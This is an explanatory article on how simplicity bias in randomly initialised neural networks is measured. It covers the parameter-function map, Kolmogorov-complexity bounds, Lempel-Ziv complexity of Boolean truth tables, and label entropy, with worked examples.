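# Complexity measures used to test the simplicity bias of neural network priors

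## Random networks, the functions they compute, and why simplicity needs a stand-in

A neural network passes its input through layers of small computing units, and a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights and biases, determines what each unit does. Training tunes those numbers on examples. Before training begins the numbers are usually random, and a network with random numbers already computes something: every input yields an output, so the network implements a function. A second random draw generally gives a different function. Over many draws some functions turn up far more often than others, and the frequent ones tend to be regular, like the function that returns 0 whatever the input. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. (The phrase has another use, for trained networks that rely too heavily on the simplest features of their data. That is a separate phenomenon.)

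Modern neural networks mostly do well on new inputs, even though they have many more weights than training examples and can memorize images with random labels. Classical learning theory implies that such flexible models should do badly. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for the explanation in networks with random weights. If such networks already tend to compute simple functions, and real problems have simple solutions, then good generalization is less surprising. Whether training has the same bias is a separate question. Testing for the bias requires a measure of simplicity. The best general definition, Kolmogorov complexity, is uncomputable, so each study uses a computable proxy, and the proxies do not all rank functions in the same order.

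### From weights to truth tables

Valle Pérez and colleagues call the rule that takes weights to functions the parameter-function map. Let Θ be the set of all weight settings and F the set of functions the architecture can express. The map sends each θ in Θ to the function f_θ in F that the network computes with those weights. Many settings give the same function. For example, if the sign of the output decides the label, doubling the final layer's weights and bias doubles the raw output but leaves its sign, and so the function, unchanged.

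Now put a probability distribution p(θ) on the weights. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a random draw lands on f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ,

where the bracket equals 1 if the network with weights θ computes f, and 0 otherwise. Put differently, P(f) is the share of weight space that belongs to f. "Prior" has its Bayesian sense here: the distribution exists before any data arrive.

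Boolean functions make P(f) measurable. A Boolean function takes n bits and returns one bit. Listing its outputs for all 2^n possible inputs in a fixed order gives a string of 2^n bits, called the truth table. With n = 2 and the inputs ordered 00, 01, 10, 11, AND has the truth table 0001 and exclusive-or has 0110. Every string of 2^n bits is the truth table of exactly one function, so there are 2^(2^n) functions, which is 16 for n = 2 and 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) for n = 7.

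Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network that has become the standard test system. It has 7 binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each and a single output, with about 2,000 weights and biases in total. A ReLU passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Running the network on all 128 possible inputs gives its complete truth table, and the researchers checked that the architecture can express almost all of the 2^128 functions. They estimated P(f) by drawing weights at random up to 10^10 times, recording the truth table each time and counting how often each table appeared.

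If every function were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^-39, and two draws out of ten billion would practically never agree. The actual frequencies spread over as many orders of magnitude as the sample size allows. The choice of weight distribution, Gaussian or uniform and with various variances, made very little difference. When the functions stand in order of frequency, the curve closely follows Zipf's law,

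P(r) = 1 / (r ln N),

where r is a function's rank and N = 2^128. The formula has no adjustable parameter. Since ln N is about 89, it gives the most frequent function roughly 1.1% of all draws and the hundredth about 0.011%.

Valle Pérez and colleagues extrapolate this curve far beyond the sampled data, to the whole list of functions, and get a range of 39 orders of magnitude in P(f). A sample of 10^10 draws cannot resolve probabilities much below 10^-10. A function that appears once gets the estimate 10^-10 however rare it really is, so experimenters usually drop such points from their plots. By the Zipf formula, only about the first 10^8 functions lie above this floor. Together they account for little more than a fifth of all draws, and the rest of the probability belongs to functions too rare for a sample of this size to measure.

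### The ideal measure and the coding theorem

Algorithmic information theory supplies the ideal notion of simplicity, and Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, set out the relevant parts. For a universal Turing machine U, an idealized computer that can run any program, the Kolmogorov complexity K_U(x) of a bit string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes U print x. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a string recording a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. A counting argument shows that nearly all strings, and therefore nearly all truth tables, are nearly incompressible. Fewer than 2^118 programs are shorter than 118 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 128-bit strings can have a description that saves more than ten bits.

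The definition depends on a seemingly arbitrary choice of machine, but the invariance theorem limits the effect of that choice. For any two universal machines U and V, K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most a constant that does not depend on x. The constant is roughly the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. It is negligible for very long strings, so people then write K(x) without naming the machine. The theorem is of little use for a 128-bit truth table, because a constant of 100 bits would satisfy it and still make any comparison between truth tables meaningless.

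K(x) is also uncomputable. A short description of x gives an upper bound on K(x), but showing that nothing shorter exists would require ruling out every shorter program. No general procedure can do this, because none can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

Even so, K(x) governs a probability. Feed a universal machine with random bits as its program (in a format where no valid program is the beginning of another) and let P(x) be the chance that it prints x. The coding theorem then holds:

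2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+O(1)),

where O(1) stands for a constant independent of x. The left half is easy. The shortest program for x has K(x) bits, coin tossing produces it with probability 2^(−K(x)), and longer programs for x can only add to that. Leonid Levin proved the right half in 1974: all the longer programs together raise the probability by no more than a constant factor. Each additional bit of complexity therefore halves the probability, up to that constant. This is simplicity bias in its purest form, though for a universal computer fed with random programs and not for a neural network.

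### A bound for ordinary maps

A network with a fixed architecture is a much weaker device. Every weight setting produces a function, and no computation runs forever. Dingle and colleagues derived a weaker statement for such computable maps, with a short argument.

Take a map g from a known, finite set of inputs, with n recording the size of that set. Run g on every input and tabulate each output x with its probability P(x). From the table build a Shannon–Fano–Elias code, a standard scheme that assigns short codewords to likely items; the codeword for x has about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits. Anyone who knows g and n can rebuild the table and decode the word, so the codeword, together with a fixed recipe, is a program for x. The shortest such program cannot be longer than this one. Hence

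P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|g,n)+O(1)),

where K(x|g,n) is the complexity of x for someone who already has g and n. A frequent output has a short codeword, and so it must be simple relative to the map. If the map is itself simple, knowing it helps little in describing x, and K(x|g,n) comes close to plain K(x).

What remains is to replace the uncomputable K by a proxy and to let two constants absorb everything unknown. For a network the result is

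P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b),

with K(f) now the proxy's value for the truth table of f. (Dingle and colleagues write −b in place of +b, which is only a convention.) This replacement is an assumption, and Dingle and colleagues present it as one, an "ansatz" that they test on examples from RNA folding to a model of financial trading.

The assumption requires the map to meet several conditions. The map must be simple, meaning that its description is much shorter than that of a typical output. It must have many possible outputs and be redundant, with far more inputs than outputs. It must be nonlinear, because a linear map cannot produce some outputs more often than others. It must also not produce many pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π, which a short program can print but look random to any practical compressor.

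Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the parameter-function map meets the conditions. The map can be described as "read the weights, put them into the architecture, evaluate the network on every input", and the length of this description grows only with the logarithm of n, while a typical truth table needs 2^n bits. The map is also highly redundant, since 2,000 weights at 32 bits each allow about 2^64,000 settings for 2^128 functions. The argument is weakest on the condition that excludes pseudorandom outputs, which they call perhaps the least understood. Their support for it is empirical: no function in their samples had both a high probability and a high value on their main complexity proxy, which is based on Lempel-Ziv compression.

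A counterexample from Dingle and colleagues shows that simplicity bias can fail when the map is not simple. They filled a 32 × 32 matrix with random entries of +1 and −1, multiplied it by random binary vectors and thresholded the result, much as one layer of a simple network would. Some outputs were vastly more frequent than others, but frequency had no relation to complexity. The matrix's 1,024 random entries are part of the map, and they shape the output more than the input does. When they instead built the matrix from shifted copies of a single regular row, simplicity bias appeared. The argument can apply to neural networks because the random parameters are the input to the parameter-function map, and the map itself is only the architecture.

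The bound does not prove that a map is biased. Dingle and colleagues estimate the slope as a ≈ log₂(N) / max K, where N is the number of outputs and max K is the largest complexity among them, and they set b to zero by default. With these values, the bound is 1/N at the highest complexity and above 1/N everywhere else, so a map that produced all its outputs equally often would satisfy it. Valle Pérez and colleagues found by counting that random networks are biased. The theory adds only that the bias, if there is one, should favour low complexity. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) suggests a rule of thumb for how much bias that takes, which is that the most probable output should typically be more than N times as probable as the least probable. Extending the Zipf curve for the 7-bit system to its end gives a factor of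 exactly N, which is the threshold.

There is also no lower bound on probability, so a simple function may be rare. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, found that outputs with probabilities far below the upper bound come from unusually simple inputs. Because most inputs are complex, the total probability of such outputs is limited.

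In practice, researchers fit the constants a and b or estimate them from limited knowledge of the map. Dingle and colleagues obtained slopes from 0.13 for a model of plant growth to 0.60 for the trading model. They set b from sampled data in most cases, and for one matrix map they abandoned the estimate of a and fitted the slope directly. Since a and b absorb the scale of whichever proxy is used, a line that closely follows the data is weak evidence that the proxy tracks Kolmogorov complexity.

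### One simple function against all the complex ones

"Random networks prefer simple functions" can mean that any single simple function is more probable than any single complex one. This is a claim about P(f), and it is what the bound and the rank plot concern. It can also mean that a typical random network computes a simple function. That is a claim about the prior over complexity, P(K), the total probability of all functions whose complexity is K:

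P(K) = Σ P(f), summed over all f with K(f) = K.

Even if each simple function is more probable than each complex one, a random network may not be more likely to compute a simple function, because the number of functions grows with complexity. The two claims are easily confused. By the same counting argument as before, about 2^K strings have complexity K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−aK), with K in true bits, then P(K) scales as 2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K). At a = 1 the two exponentials cancel and P(K) is flat. At any smaller a, P(K) rises with K because the number of functions grows faster than the probability of each one falls.

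A toy example with 1,364 functions illustrates this by comparing a weak bias (a = 1/2) with a strong one (a = 1). Complexity K takes only the values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with 2^K functions at each value.

| K | Number of functions | Weak bias: P(f) of each | Weak bias: P(K) | Strong bias: P(f) of each | Strong bias: P(K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.81% | 3.2% | 5.0% | 20% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.40% | 6.5% | 1.25% | 20% |
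| 6 | 64 | 0.20% | 12.9% | 0.31% | 20% |
| 8 | 256 | 0.10% | 25.8% | 0.08% | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.05% | 51.6% | 0.02% | 20% |

Under the weak bias, each of the simplest functions is sixteen times as probable as each of the most complex ones, yet more than half of all draws have the highest complexity. Comparing values of P(f) would therefore correctly reveal a simplicity bias, even though a handful of random draws would consist mostly of complex functions.

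Real networks can behave in either way, depending on the spread of their weights. Consider a deep network with tanh units, which squash every number into the range from −1 to 1, and weights drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ_w (rescaled for the width of each layer). When σ_w is small, the signals from two different inputs grow more alike from layer to layer until they are indistinguishable, and the network gives almost all inputs the same label. This is called the ordered regime. Above a threshold in σ_w, the network enters the chaotic regime, where even very similar inputs drift apart as they pass through the layers, and their labels are almost unrelated if the network is deep enough. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, review the earlier work on these regimes and show that all functions become equally likely in the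 extreme chaotic limit. ReLU networks have no chaotic regime of the same kind, and their P(f) barely changes with σ_w, so experimenters use tanh when they want to weaken the bias.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did so in the published version of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using 7-bit functions and a tanh network of ten layers, each 40 units wide. At σ_w = 1 they found P(K) nearly flat, as in the right-hand column of the table. At σ_w = 8, deep in the chaotic regime, most draws gave complex functions, but P(f) still favoured simple ones. They estimate that the simplest functions at σ_w = 8 are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. The average probability is 3 × 10^-39, so each of the simplest functions has a probability of about 3 × 10^-14 and would be expected about once in thirty trillion draws.

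A flat P(K) is a weaker result than the slogan suggests, because it means only that a random network is about as likely to compute a function of high complexity as one of low complexity. Still, random networks at σ_w = 1 compute far simpler functions than those picked uniformly at random. Under an ideal measure, half of the uniformly picked functions have the maximum complexity and another quarter are one bit below it. Whether most random networks compute simple functions depends on the measure and on the threshold for calling a function simple. P(K) depends more on the choice of proxy than P(f) does, because the proxy determines how many functions share each value of K, and a given proxy is not guaranteed to reproduce the 2^K growth that the cancellation requires.

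### What a stand-in has to do

A proxy must be computable, and in practice fast to calculate, because it has to be run on every distinct function in samples of 10^8 draws or more.

The stand-in should also not depend on choices unrelated to the function, such as the order of inputs in a truth table. In numerical order, the function that copies the last of seven input bits has the truth table 010101…, while the function that copies the first has 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. The two functions differ only in how the input bits are numbered, but a measure that treats the table as a string may score them differently, and a scrambled order of inputs would make both tables look random. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the order is not a property of the function, but say its effect is negligible for simple orders such as the numerical one.

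The hardest requirement for a proxy is to tell regular functions from random ones. The table 010101… contains 64 ones, and so does a random shuffle of it, so a measure that only counts ones cannot separate them. A compressor can, but it misses the simple rule behind the digits of π. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several proxies on their 7-bit system and found that they were correlated but that some recognized regularity better than others. They left open which proxy best captures the regularity of real problems. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) points out that a frequent output can appear to violate simplicity bias because it looks complex when it is in fact simple. So when a frequent function has a high measured complexity, either the network favours a complex function or the proxy has missed a pattern, and counting more draws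 will not show which.

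## Lempel-Ziv compression of truth tables

One way to tell a regular truth table from a random one is to try to compress it. In 1976 Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published a procedure that cuts a string into words, each a pattern that has not occurred before. The number of words is the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity. *A Survey on Complexity Measures of Pseudo-Random Sequences* (2024) describes it as a measure of how quickly new patterns emerge along a sequence, and notes that the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithms grew out of the same procedure. Dingle and colleagues adapted the word count to approximate Kolmogorov complexity, and Valle Pérez and colleagues used this version as their main measure for neural networks.

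### Cutting a table into words

*On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size* (Estevez-Rams, Lora Serrano and colleagues, 2013) gives the exact rule for dividing a string into words. Each word starts right after the previous one and is the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. A stretch has occurred before if a copy of it lies in the part of the string that ends one symbol earlier than the stretch itself, so the copy may overlap the stretch. The final word may be a repeat, because the string can end before a new stretch appears.

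Take the function of four bits that returns 1 when at least three of its inputs are 1. With the 16 inputs in numerical order, its truth table is 0000000100010111. Reading from left to right gives four words:

| Word | Positions | Why it ends there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Nothing comes before it |
| 0000001 | 2–8 | The six zeros copy positions 1–6; with the 1 added, the stretch is new |
| 000101 | 9–14 | 00010 copies positions 5–9; with the next 1 added, the stretch is new |
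| 11 | 15–16 | 11 copies positions 14–15, but the table ends here |

Reading the same table from right to left gives 1110100010000000, which splits into five words (1 · 110 · 100 · 010000 · 000). The number of words therefore depends on the direction of reading.

### From a word count to a complexity value

For a string x of length L, let N→ and N← be the numbers of words in the two directions. The formula in this literature is

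K(x) = log₂(L) × (N→ + N←) / 2,

except that a string of all zeros or all ones gets K(x) = log₂(L). The example has L = 16, so K = 4 × 4.5 = 18.

The factor log₂(L) converts the number of words into a rough number of bits. Each word is a copy of earlier material plus one new symbol, and pointing to one of L places to copy from takes about log₂(L) bits. The formula ignores the bits needed to state the copy's length. For very long random strings, the number of words approaches L / log₂(L), so K approaches L, as Kolmogorov complexity does. A constant string needs the special case because the rule always cuts it into two words, the first symbol and the rest, even though describing it takes little more than stating its length.

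Averaging the two directions makes the scale finer, which is the reason Valle Pérez and colleagues give for it. On a 128-bit table a single reading can only produce multiples of 7, while the average moves in steps of 3.5. Applying the rule by hand to some functions of seven bits gives these values:

| Function of seven bits | Words forwards | Words backwards | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | (special case) | (special case) | 7 |
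| 1 only if all seven bits are 1 | 2 | 3 | 17.5 |
| Copy the first bit, or the last | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| Copy any of the five middle bits | 4 | 4 | 28 |
| 1 if the last two bits agree | 4 | 4 | 28 |
| Parity: 1 if the number of ones is odd | 13 | 13 | 91 |

The highest value Mingard and colleagues found among 10^8 random 128-bit strings was 179, which corresponds to an average of 25.5 words. The measure can take fewer than fifty distinct values up to that maximum, and practically all of the 2^128 functions have one of them.

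Researchers prefer the 1976 count to an ordinary compression program because the strings are short. A 128-bit table fills only 16 bytes, so the fixed overhead of a compressed file would outweigh any reduction in size. The 1976 procedure avoids this overhead because it only counts words and produces no file. Mingard and colleagues say it is thought to work better on short strings than other measures based on lossless compression, although other Lempel-Ziv methods are more widely used.

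### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 10^8 random weight settings for the standard 7-bit network and plotted each function's frequency against its LZ complexity. Every high-probability function had low complexity, in line with the bound P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b). The bias also appeared with other weight distributions.

The experiments also varied network depth, with 10^6 draws for each architecture. A perceptron, which has no hidden layer, produced fewer high-complexity functions than a network with two hidden layers, most likely because it can express fewer functions overall. Expressivity hardly changed beyond two hidden layers, but the distribution moved towards simpler functions in networks of five and eight layers.

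The main plot leaves out every function that appeared only once, because its estimated probability of 10^-8 may be far too high. Including these functions would add a horizontal row of points at the bottom of the plot, extending far into the high-complexity range, as if probability stopped falling at 10^-8. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared samples of 10^6, 10^7 and 10^8 draws and found that the row moves down as the sample grows, so it reflects the sample size rather than the network.

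If Zipf's law holds for the whole list of functions, removing the row of functions drawn only once discards about five in six of the 10^8 draws. The plot of P(f) against K therefore describes only the most common functions, which together receive about a sixth of the draws. The prior over complexity, P(K), can use every draw, because an experimenter can measure a function's complexity after seeing it once.

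The finding that common functions are simple is more reliable than the weaknesses of LZ might suggest, because the measure errs mainly by overestimating complexity. A table that splits into few words has a short description, the list of copies and new symbols, but a table that splits into many words may also have a short description that the procedure misses. Such errors could only have produced apparent exceptions, frequent functions with high LZ values, and none appeared. The same reasoning does not support the converse claim that rare functions are complex.

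However, a table can have a low LZ value simply because nearly all its entries are the same. A table with three ones and 125 zeros splits into at most eight words wherever the ones are, so its K is at most 56. That is well below the value for parity, even if the three positions follow no rule. The plot alone therefore cannot show whether random networks favour patterned tables or merely unbalanced ones.

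### The order of the inputs

The four-bit function that copies its last bit shows how much the order of the inputs can affect K. In numerical order its table is 0101010101010101, which splits into 0 · 1 · 01010101010101. The backward reading also gives three words, so K = 12. Shuffling the 16 inputs can produce the table 0110100011100101, which splits into 0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 0111 · 0010 · 1. Both directions give seven words, so K = 28. The function still copies one bit, but its K is higher than that of the "at least three" function in numerical order.

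Mingard and colleagues accept that a complicated order of the inputs would change the LZ values and lead to a very different P(K). They reply that describing such an order would itself take many bits, so the new values would not reflect the true complexity of the data. This argument is strong for 128 inputs, because singling out a typical one of the 128! possible orders takes about 716 bits, more than five times the length of the truth table. Numerical order can be described in a few words, so it adds almost nothing to the length of the description.

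This rules out scrambled orders but still leaves many simple ones. Renumbering the seven input bits gives 5,040 versions of numerical order, and specifying any one of them takes at most 13 bits. The choice of version has a mild effect on the values above, where copying the first bit scores 21 and copying the second scores 28. A fully connected network whose first-layer weights all come from the same distribution produces these two functions equally often, so the difference of 7 comes from the measure alone. That is too small to change the overall trend on a scale that runs to 179, but it does mean that a gap of one word between two simple functions tells us very little.

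### Short tables and the top of the scale

The shuffled 16-bit table scored 28, which is more than the 16 bits needed to write it out. The formula also overestimates complexity for longer tables. Almost all 128-bit strings have a Kolmogorov complexity close to 128, but LZ values go up to 179.

The scaling by log₂(L) is exact only in the limit of very long strings, and the limit is remote. Estevez-Rams and colleagues quote the upper bound that Lempel and Ziv derived for the number of words C in a binary string,

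C < L / ((1 − ε) log₂ L), with ε = 2(1 + log₂ log₂ 2L) / log₂ L.

The bound limits the word count only if ε is below 1. For a truth table with seven input bits, L = 128 and ε is 8/7, so the bound sets no limit. The string would need about 4 × 10^50 symbols for ε to fall to 0.1.

Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that LZ spreads the most complex truth tables over a wider range of values than an ideal measure would, but say they are not usually interested in the most complex functions. That is a fair answer for the plot of P(f), since the common functions are simple. It is less reassuring for P(K), especially in the chaotic regime, where most draws are complex.

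There are too many functions (2^128) to count directly how many have each LZ value, and a uniform sample of 10^8 tables contains only complex ones. Mingard and colleagues therefore extended the sampled curve to lower complexities with a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The line ends at the lowest complexity, K = 7, where the count is known exactly because only the two constant functions have that value. They used this line to estimate the average P(f) at each complexity over the full range, and they call the approximation crude.

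Mingard and colleagues repeated their measurements on smaller systems, where every function can be counted (65,536 for four input bits and about 4.3 billion for five), and saw the same qualitative difference between ordered and chaotic networks. However, these truth tables have only 16 and 32 bits, which makes the errors of LZ more pronounced. For example, the table for parity on four bits, 0110100110010110, splits into 0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 1100 · 1011 · 0 and reads the same backwards, so K = 28. The shuffled table had the same value. The parity table is too short for the repetition in its pattern to lower K.

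### Regular functions with high scores

Some errors remain even in long strings. Estevez-Rams and colleagues computed the LZ complexity of the binary digits of π, √2 and the golden ratio. Beyond about 1,000 digits, the LZ complexity of all three was indistinguishable from that of random strings, although a short program can print any of them. The procedure detects only repeated substrings, and these digits contain no more repetition than random strings do.

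Estevez-Rams and colleagues construct a string that, they argue, has the highest possible LZ complexity for its length. They go through all binary strings in order of length and append each one that would count as a new word, so the result begins 0 · 1 · 00 · 11 · 000 · 101 · 0000. Random strings had lower LZ complexity on average at almost every length they tested, up to a million symbols, though short random strings can come close. A few lines of code can generate the constructed string, so a string with maximal LZ complexity can have very low Kolmogorov complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite this result to explain why some functions with maximal LZ values need not be random. They suspect that the bias of neural networks follows a finer notion of simplicity than LZ, since trained networks can do well on such functions.

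Parity shows how much the length of the table matters. With inputs in numerical order, adding a new leading input bit appends an inverted copy of the parity table to the original, so 01 becomes 0110, which becomes 01101001. Repeating this step produces the Thue–Morse sequence. *Cyclic Complexity of Words* (2014) defines the sequence by a substitution that replaces every 0 with 01 and every 1 with 10, which is how the parity table changes when the new input bit is added last.

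Parity's truth table is the Thue-Morse sequence, which is not periodic but contains long repeats. *On repetitiveness measures of Thue-Morse words* (Kutsukake, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020) proves that a closely related Lempel-Ziv rule divides the first 2^n symbols into exactly 2n words. The 1976 rule also includes one new symbol in each word, so its count is slightly lower, 13 instead of 14 for n = 7. With 20 input bits, parity has about 40 words, while a random table of the same length has roughly 52,000. With seven bits, parity has 13 words and the maximum is about 26. Lempel-Ziv complexity therefore rates parity as very simple when there are many input bits, but as moderately complex on the seven-bit system that most experiments use. Sensitivity measures give parity the highest possible score, because flipping any input bit changes its output.

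LZ can also give the same score to functions that a network treats differently. Mingard and colleagues considered two functions of five input bits: one copies the fourth bit, so its table repeats 0011 eight times, and the other is 1 when the last two bits agree, so its table repeats 1001 eight times. Both tables split into four words in each direction, so both have K = 20. Mingard and colleagues chose the first function as an example of a simple function that is easy to learn. The second never appeared in 10^8 draws from a tanh network with σ_w = 1, which shows that a low LZ value is not enough to make a function common. Its absence does not violate the bound, which only limits probability from above, or show that the function is rarer than average, because the average probability of a 5-bit function is only about 2 × 10^-10.

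## Label entropy: counting how many inputs are labelled 1

The plot of probability against LZ complexity did not show whether random networks are biased towards tables with a pattern or merely towards tables in which one label dominates. Label entropy helps distinguish these possibilities because it depends only on how many inputs get each label.

Let t be the number of inputs that a function f labels 1, and let p = t / 2^n be their share of all inputs. The label entropy is

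H(f) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Label entropy is 0 for the two constant functions and rises to 1 for a balanced function, which labels exactly half of the inputs 1. Swapping the two labels does not change the entropy.

Counting shows why such a crude number says anything about complexity. A function with t ones corresponds to a choice of t positions in the truth table, so the number of functions with a given t is a binomial coefficient. For seven input bits the counts are:

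| Inputs labelled 1 (t, out of 128) | Label entropy | Number of functions | Bits needed to pick out one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 128 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 40 |
| 64 | 1 | 2.4 × 10^37 | 124 |

We can describe a function by giving t, the number of inputs it labels 1, and its place in the list of all functions with that t. A function with eight ones therefore has a description of about 47 bits (7 for t and 40 for the place in the list), far below the 128 bits of the full table. Low entropy thus puts an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, but a function with high entropy can still have low Kolmogorov complexity.

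Low entropy is also rare among Boolean functions. For a function picked uniformly at random, t has the same distribution as the number of heads in 128 fair coin tosses. About 95% of functions have between 53 and 75 ones, so their entropy is above 0.97.

### A flat distribution over t

Random networks behave very differently, and for the simplest one there is an exact result. A perceptron without a bias term multiplies each input bit by a weight, adds up the products and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. Write P(t) for the probability that a random network labels exactly t inputs 1. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, proved that this perceptron has

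P(t) = 2^(−n) for every t from 0 to 2^n − 1.

The value t = 2^n cannot occur, because the all-zero input always gives a sum of 0 and hence the label 0.

The theorem assumes that the input bits are 0 and 1 and that flipping the sign of any weight leaves the distribution of the weights unchanged. Gaussian weights with mean zero have this symmetry, as do uniform weights on an interval centred at zero. The weights need not be independent or have the same spread. The proof also requires exact ties between sums of weights to have probability zero. Weights that can only be +1 or −1 violate this condition. With two inputs, they give t = 1 half the time and never give t = 2.

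The proof draws the weights in two steps, first their sizes and then their signs. By symmetry, all 2^n sign patterns are equally likely whatever the sizes are. Call the set of weights with a positive sign S, and write A(S) for the sum of their sizes. An input x selects the set X of weights whose bits are 1, and the perceptron's sum w·x is the total size of the positive weights in X minus the total size of the negative ones. Now let Y contain the weights that belong to exactly one of the sets S and X. Then

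A(Y) = A(S) − w·x,

so the perceptron labels x with 1 exactly when A(Y) < A(S). As x runs through all the inputs, Y runs through all 2^n possible sets of weights, once each. Hence t is the number of sets whose total size is smaller than A(S). In other words, t is the rank of A(S) among all the totals, counting from zero. Without ties, the 2^n sign patterns have 2^n different ranks, one for each value of t.

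Three weights of sizes 2, 3 and 4 have eight possible totals: 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9. If the first and third weights are positive and the second is negative, A(S) is 2 + 4 = 6. Five totals are smaller than 6, so t = 5. Each of the eight sign patterns gives a different t.

This theorem is closely related to a result in statistics. Hartigan (1969) called the values of a statistic on subsets of a sample "typical" for a parameter if the parameter is equally likely to fall into each of the intervals between the ordered values. If the weights are the sample, the perceptron's sums are subset sums and t counts how many are above zero. A flat P(t) means that zero is equally likely to fall into each of the 2^n intervals. *Sets of Typical Subsamples* (Atkins and Sherman, 1990) gives a group-theoretic condition under which a collection of subsets has this property for a continuous variable symmetric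 about zero.

### Why a flat distribution is a strong bias

Every value of t has the same total probability, but the number of functions that share it varies greatly. With seven input bits, the constant-0 function is the only one with t = 0, so its probability is 1/128. Seven functions have t = 1, so their average probability is 1/896. There are only seven because the one input labelled 1 must contain a single 1. If it contained several, their weights could have a positive sum only if at least one weight was positive, and the input with a 1 in that position alone would also be labelled 1.

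The number of functions grows quickly from there. For a perceptron with five inputs, Mingard and colleagues found 370 different balanced functions in 10^10 draws. These functions have an average probability of about 1/11,800, compared with 1/32 for the constant-0 function.

The contrast would be far greater in a network that can express every function. With seven inputs and the same flat P(t), functions with eight ones would have an average probability of about 5 × 10^-15 in such a network, and balanced functions would have an average probability of about 3 × 10^-40. The constant-0 function would be more than 10^37 times as probable as the average balanced function.

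A typical perceptron still has fairly high entropy. About half of all draws have between 32 and 96 ones out of 128, and so an entropy of at least 0.81. The average over all draws is about 0.72, compared with 0.99 for functions picked uniformly at random. As with a flat P(K), the prior strongly favours some individual functions over others, but the typical draw shifts only modestly.

The flat P(t) proves that the perceptron is biased, which the coding theorem's bound could not prove. It also implies that the perceptron is biased towards functions with short logical formulas, since a function that labels few inputs 1 always has a short formula.

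### Adding a bias term

A bias term b is a random number that the perceptron adds to its sum before checking the sign. A vanishingly small b affects only the label of the all-zero input, which becomes 1 with probability 1/2. Mingard and colleagues show that P(t) then equals 2^(−(n+1)) at t = 0 and t = 2^n, and stays at 2^(−n) for every t in between. This halves the probability of the constant-0 function.

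Larger bias terms have the opposite effect. For a perceptron with seven inputs, the probability of t = 0 soon rose above 1/128 and approached 1/2 as the researchers drew b from wider Gaussians. A very large b outweighs the inputs, so its sign decides every label.

The way the inputs are coded matters as much as the bias term. If the bits are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, opposite inputs have opposite sums, so a perceptron without a bias term always labels exactly half of the inputs 1, and every function it can express has entropy 1. A perceptron on 0/1 inputs computes the same function as one on −1/1 inputs with a bias term equal to the sum of its weights. Mingard and colleagues regard the −1/1 case as a singular exception and found that adding a bias term or a few ReLU layers restores the preference for low entropy. Still, the exception shows that the flat P(t) depends on the input coding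 as well as on the perceptron.

### Adding ReLU layers

Adding layers without a nonlinearity does not change P(t). With ReLU layers, the probability of t = 0 is at least 2^(−n). A further theorem describes the effect of depth in networks with Gaussian weights, in the limit of infinitely wide layers. If the network has no bias terms, adding a ReLU layer never raises the average label entropy for any set of inputs, and it lowers the average if any two of the inputs have a correlation below 1. (The correlation is the cosine of the angle between two inputs, or between the network's responses to them.) The result also holds with bias terms of large enough spread. With a smaller spread, Mingard and colleagues could prove it only for networks with enough layers.

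The reason is that each ReLU layer makes the responses to different inputs more alike. Without bias terms, a layer turns a correlation ρ into

ρ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π, where θ = arccos ρ.

A perceptron with Gaussian weights gives the inputs 1000000 and 0100000, whose correlation is 0, the same label half of the time. One ReLU layer raises the correlation to 0.32 and the chance of equal labels to 60%. A second layer raises them to 0.49 and 66%, and a third to 0.60 and 71%. When inputs share a label more often, one label is more likely to dominate the table.

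Experimental results from finite networks are consistent with this. In networks with seven inputs and hidden layers of 64 units, P(t) curved upwards at both ends as layers were added but stayed fairly flat in the middle, even with eight hidden layers. In very deep networks, the two constant functions have almost all of the probability, about half each.

Hidden layers also strengthen the bias by increasing the number of functions a network can express. A seven-input perceptron with a bias term can express about 8.4 × 10^9 functions, while a network with one hidden layer of 64 units can express all 2^128. Nearly all the additional functions have high entropy, so even if P(t) stayed the same, many more functions would share the probability of each middle value of t.

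Other activation functions can remove the preference for low entropy. In a tanh network without bias terms and with −1/1 inputs, opposite inputs always get opposite labels, so every function is balanced. Deep in the chaotic regime, all of these functions become equally likely. Depth can thus concentrate almost all the probability on two constant functions or leave no preference at all.

### The same imbalance on images

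The fraction of inputs with a given label is also easy to measure on images, where a complete truth table is infeasible. Mingard and colleagues drew 10^5 random weight settings for a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images, and ran the network with each setting on 100 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR10 (small photographs). These networks also tended to give most images the same label.

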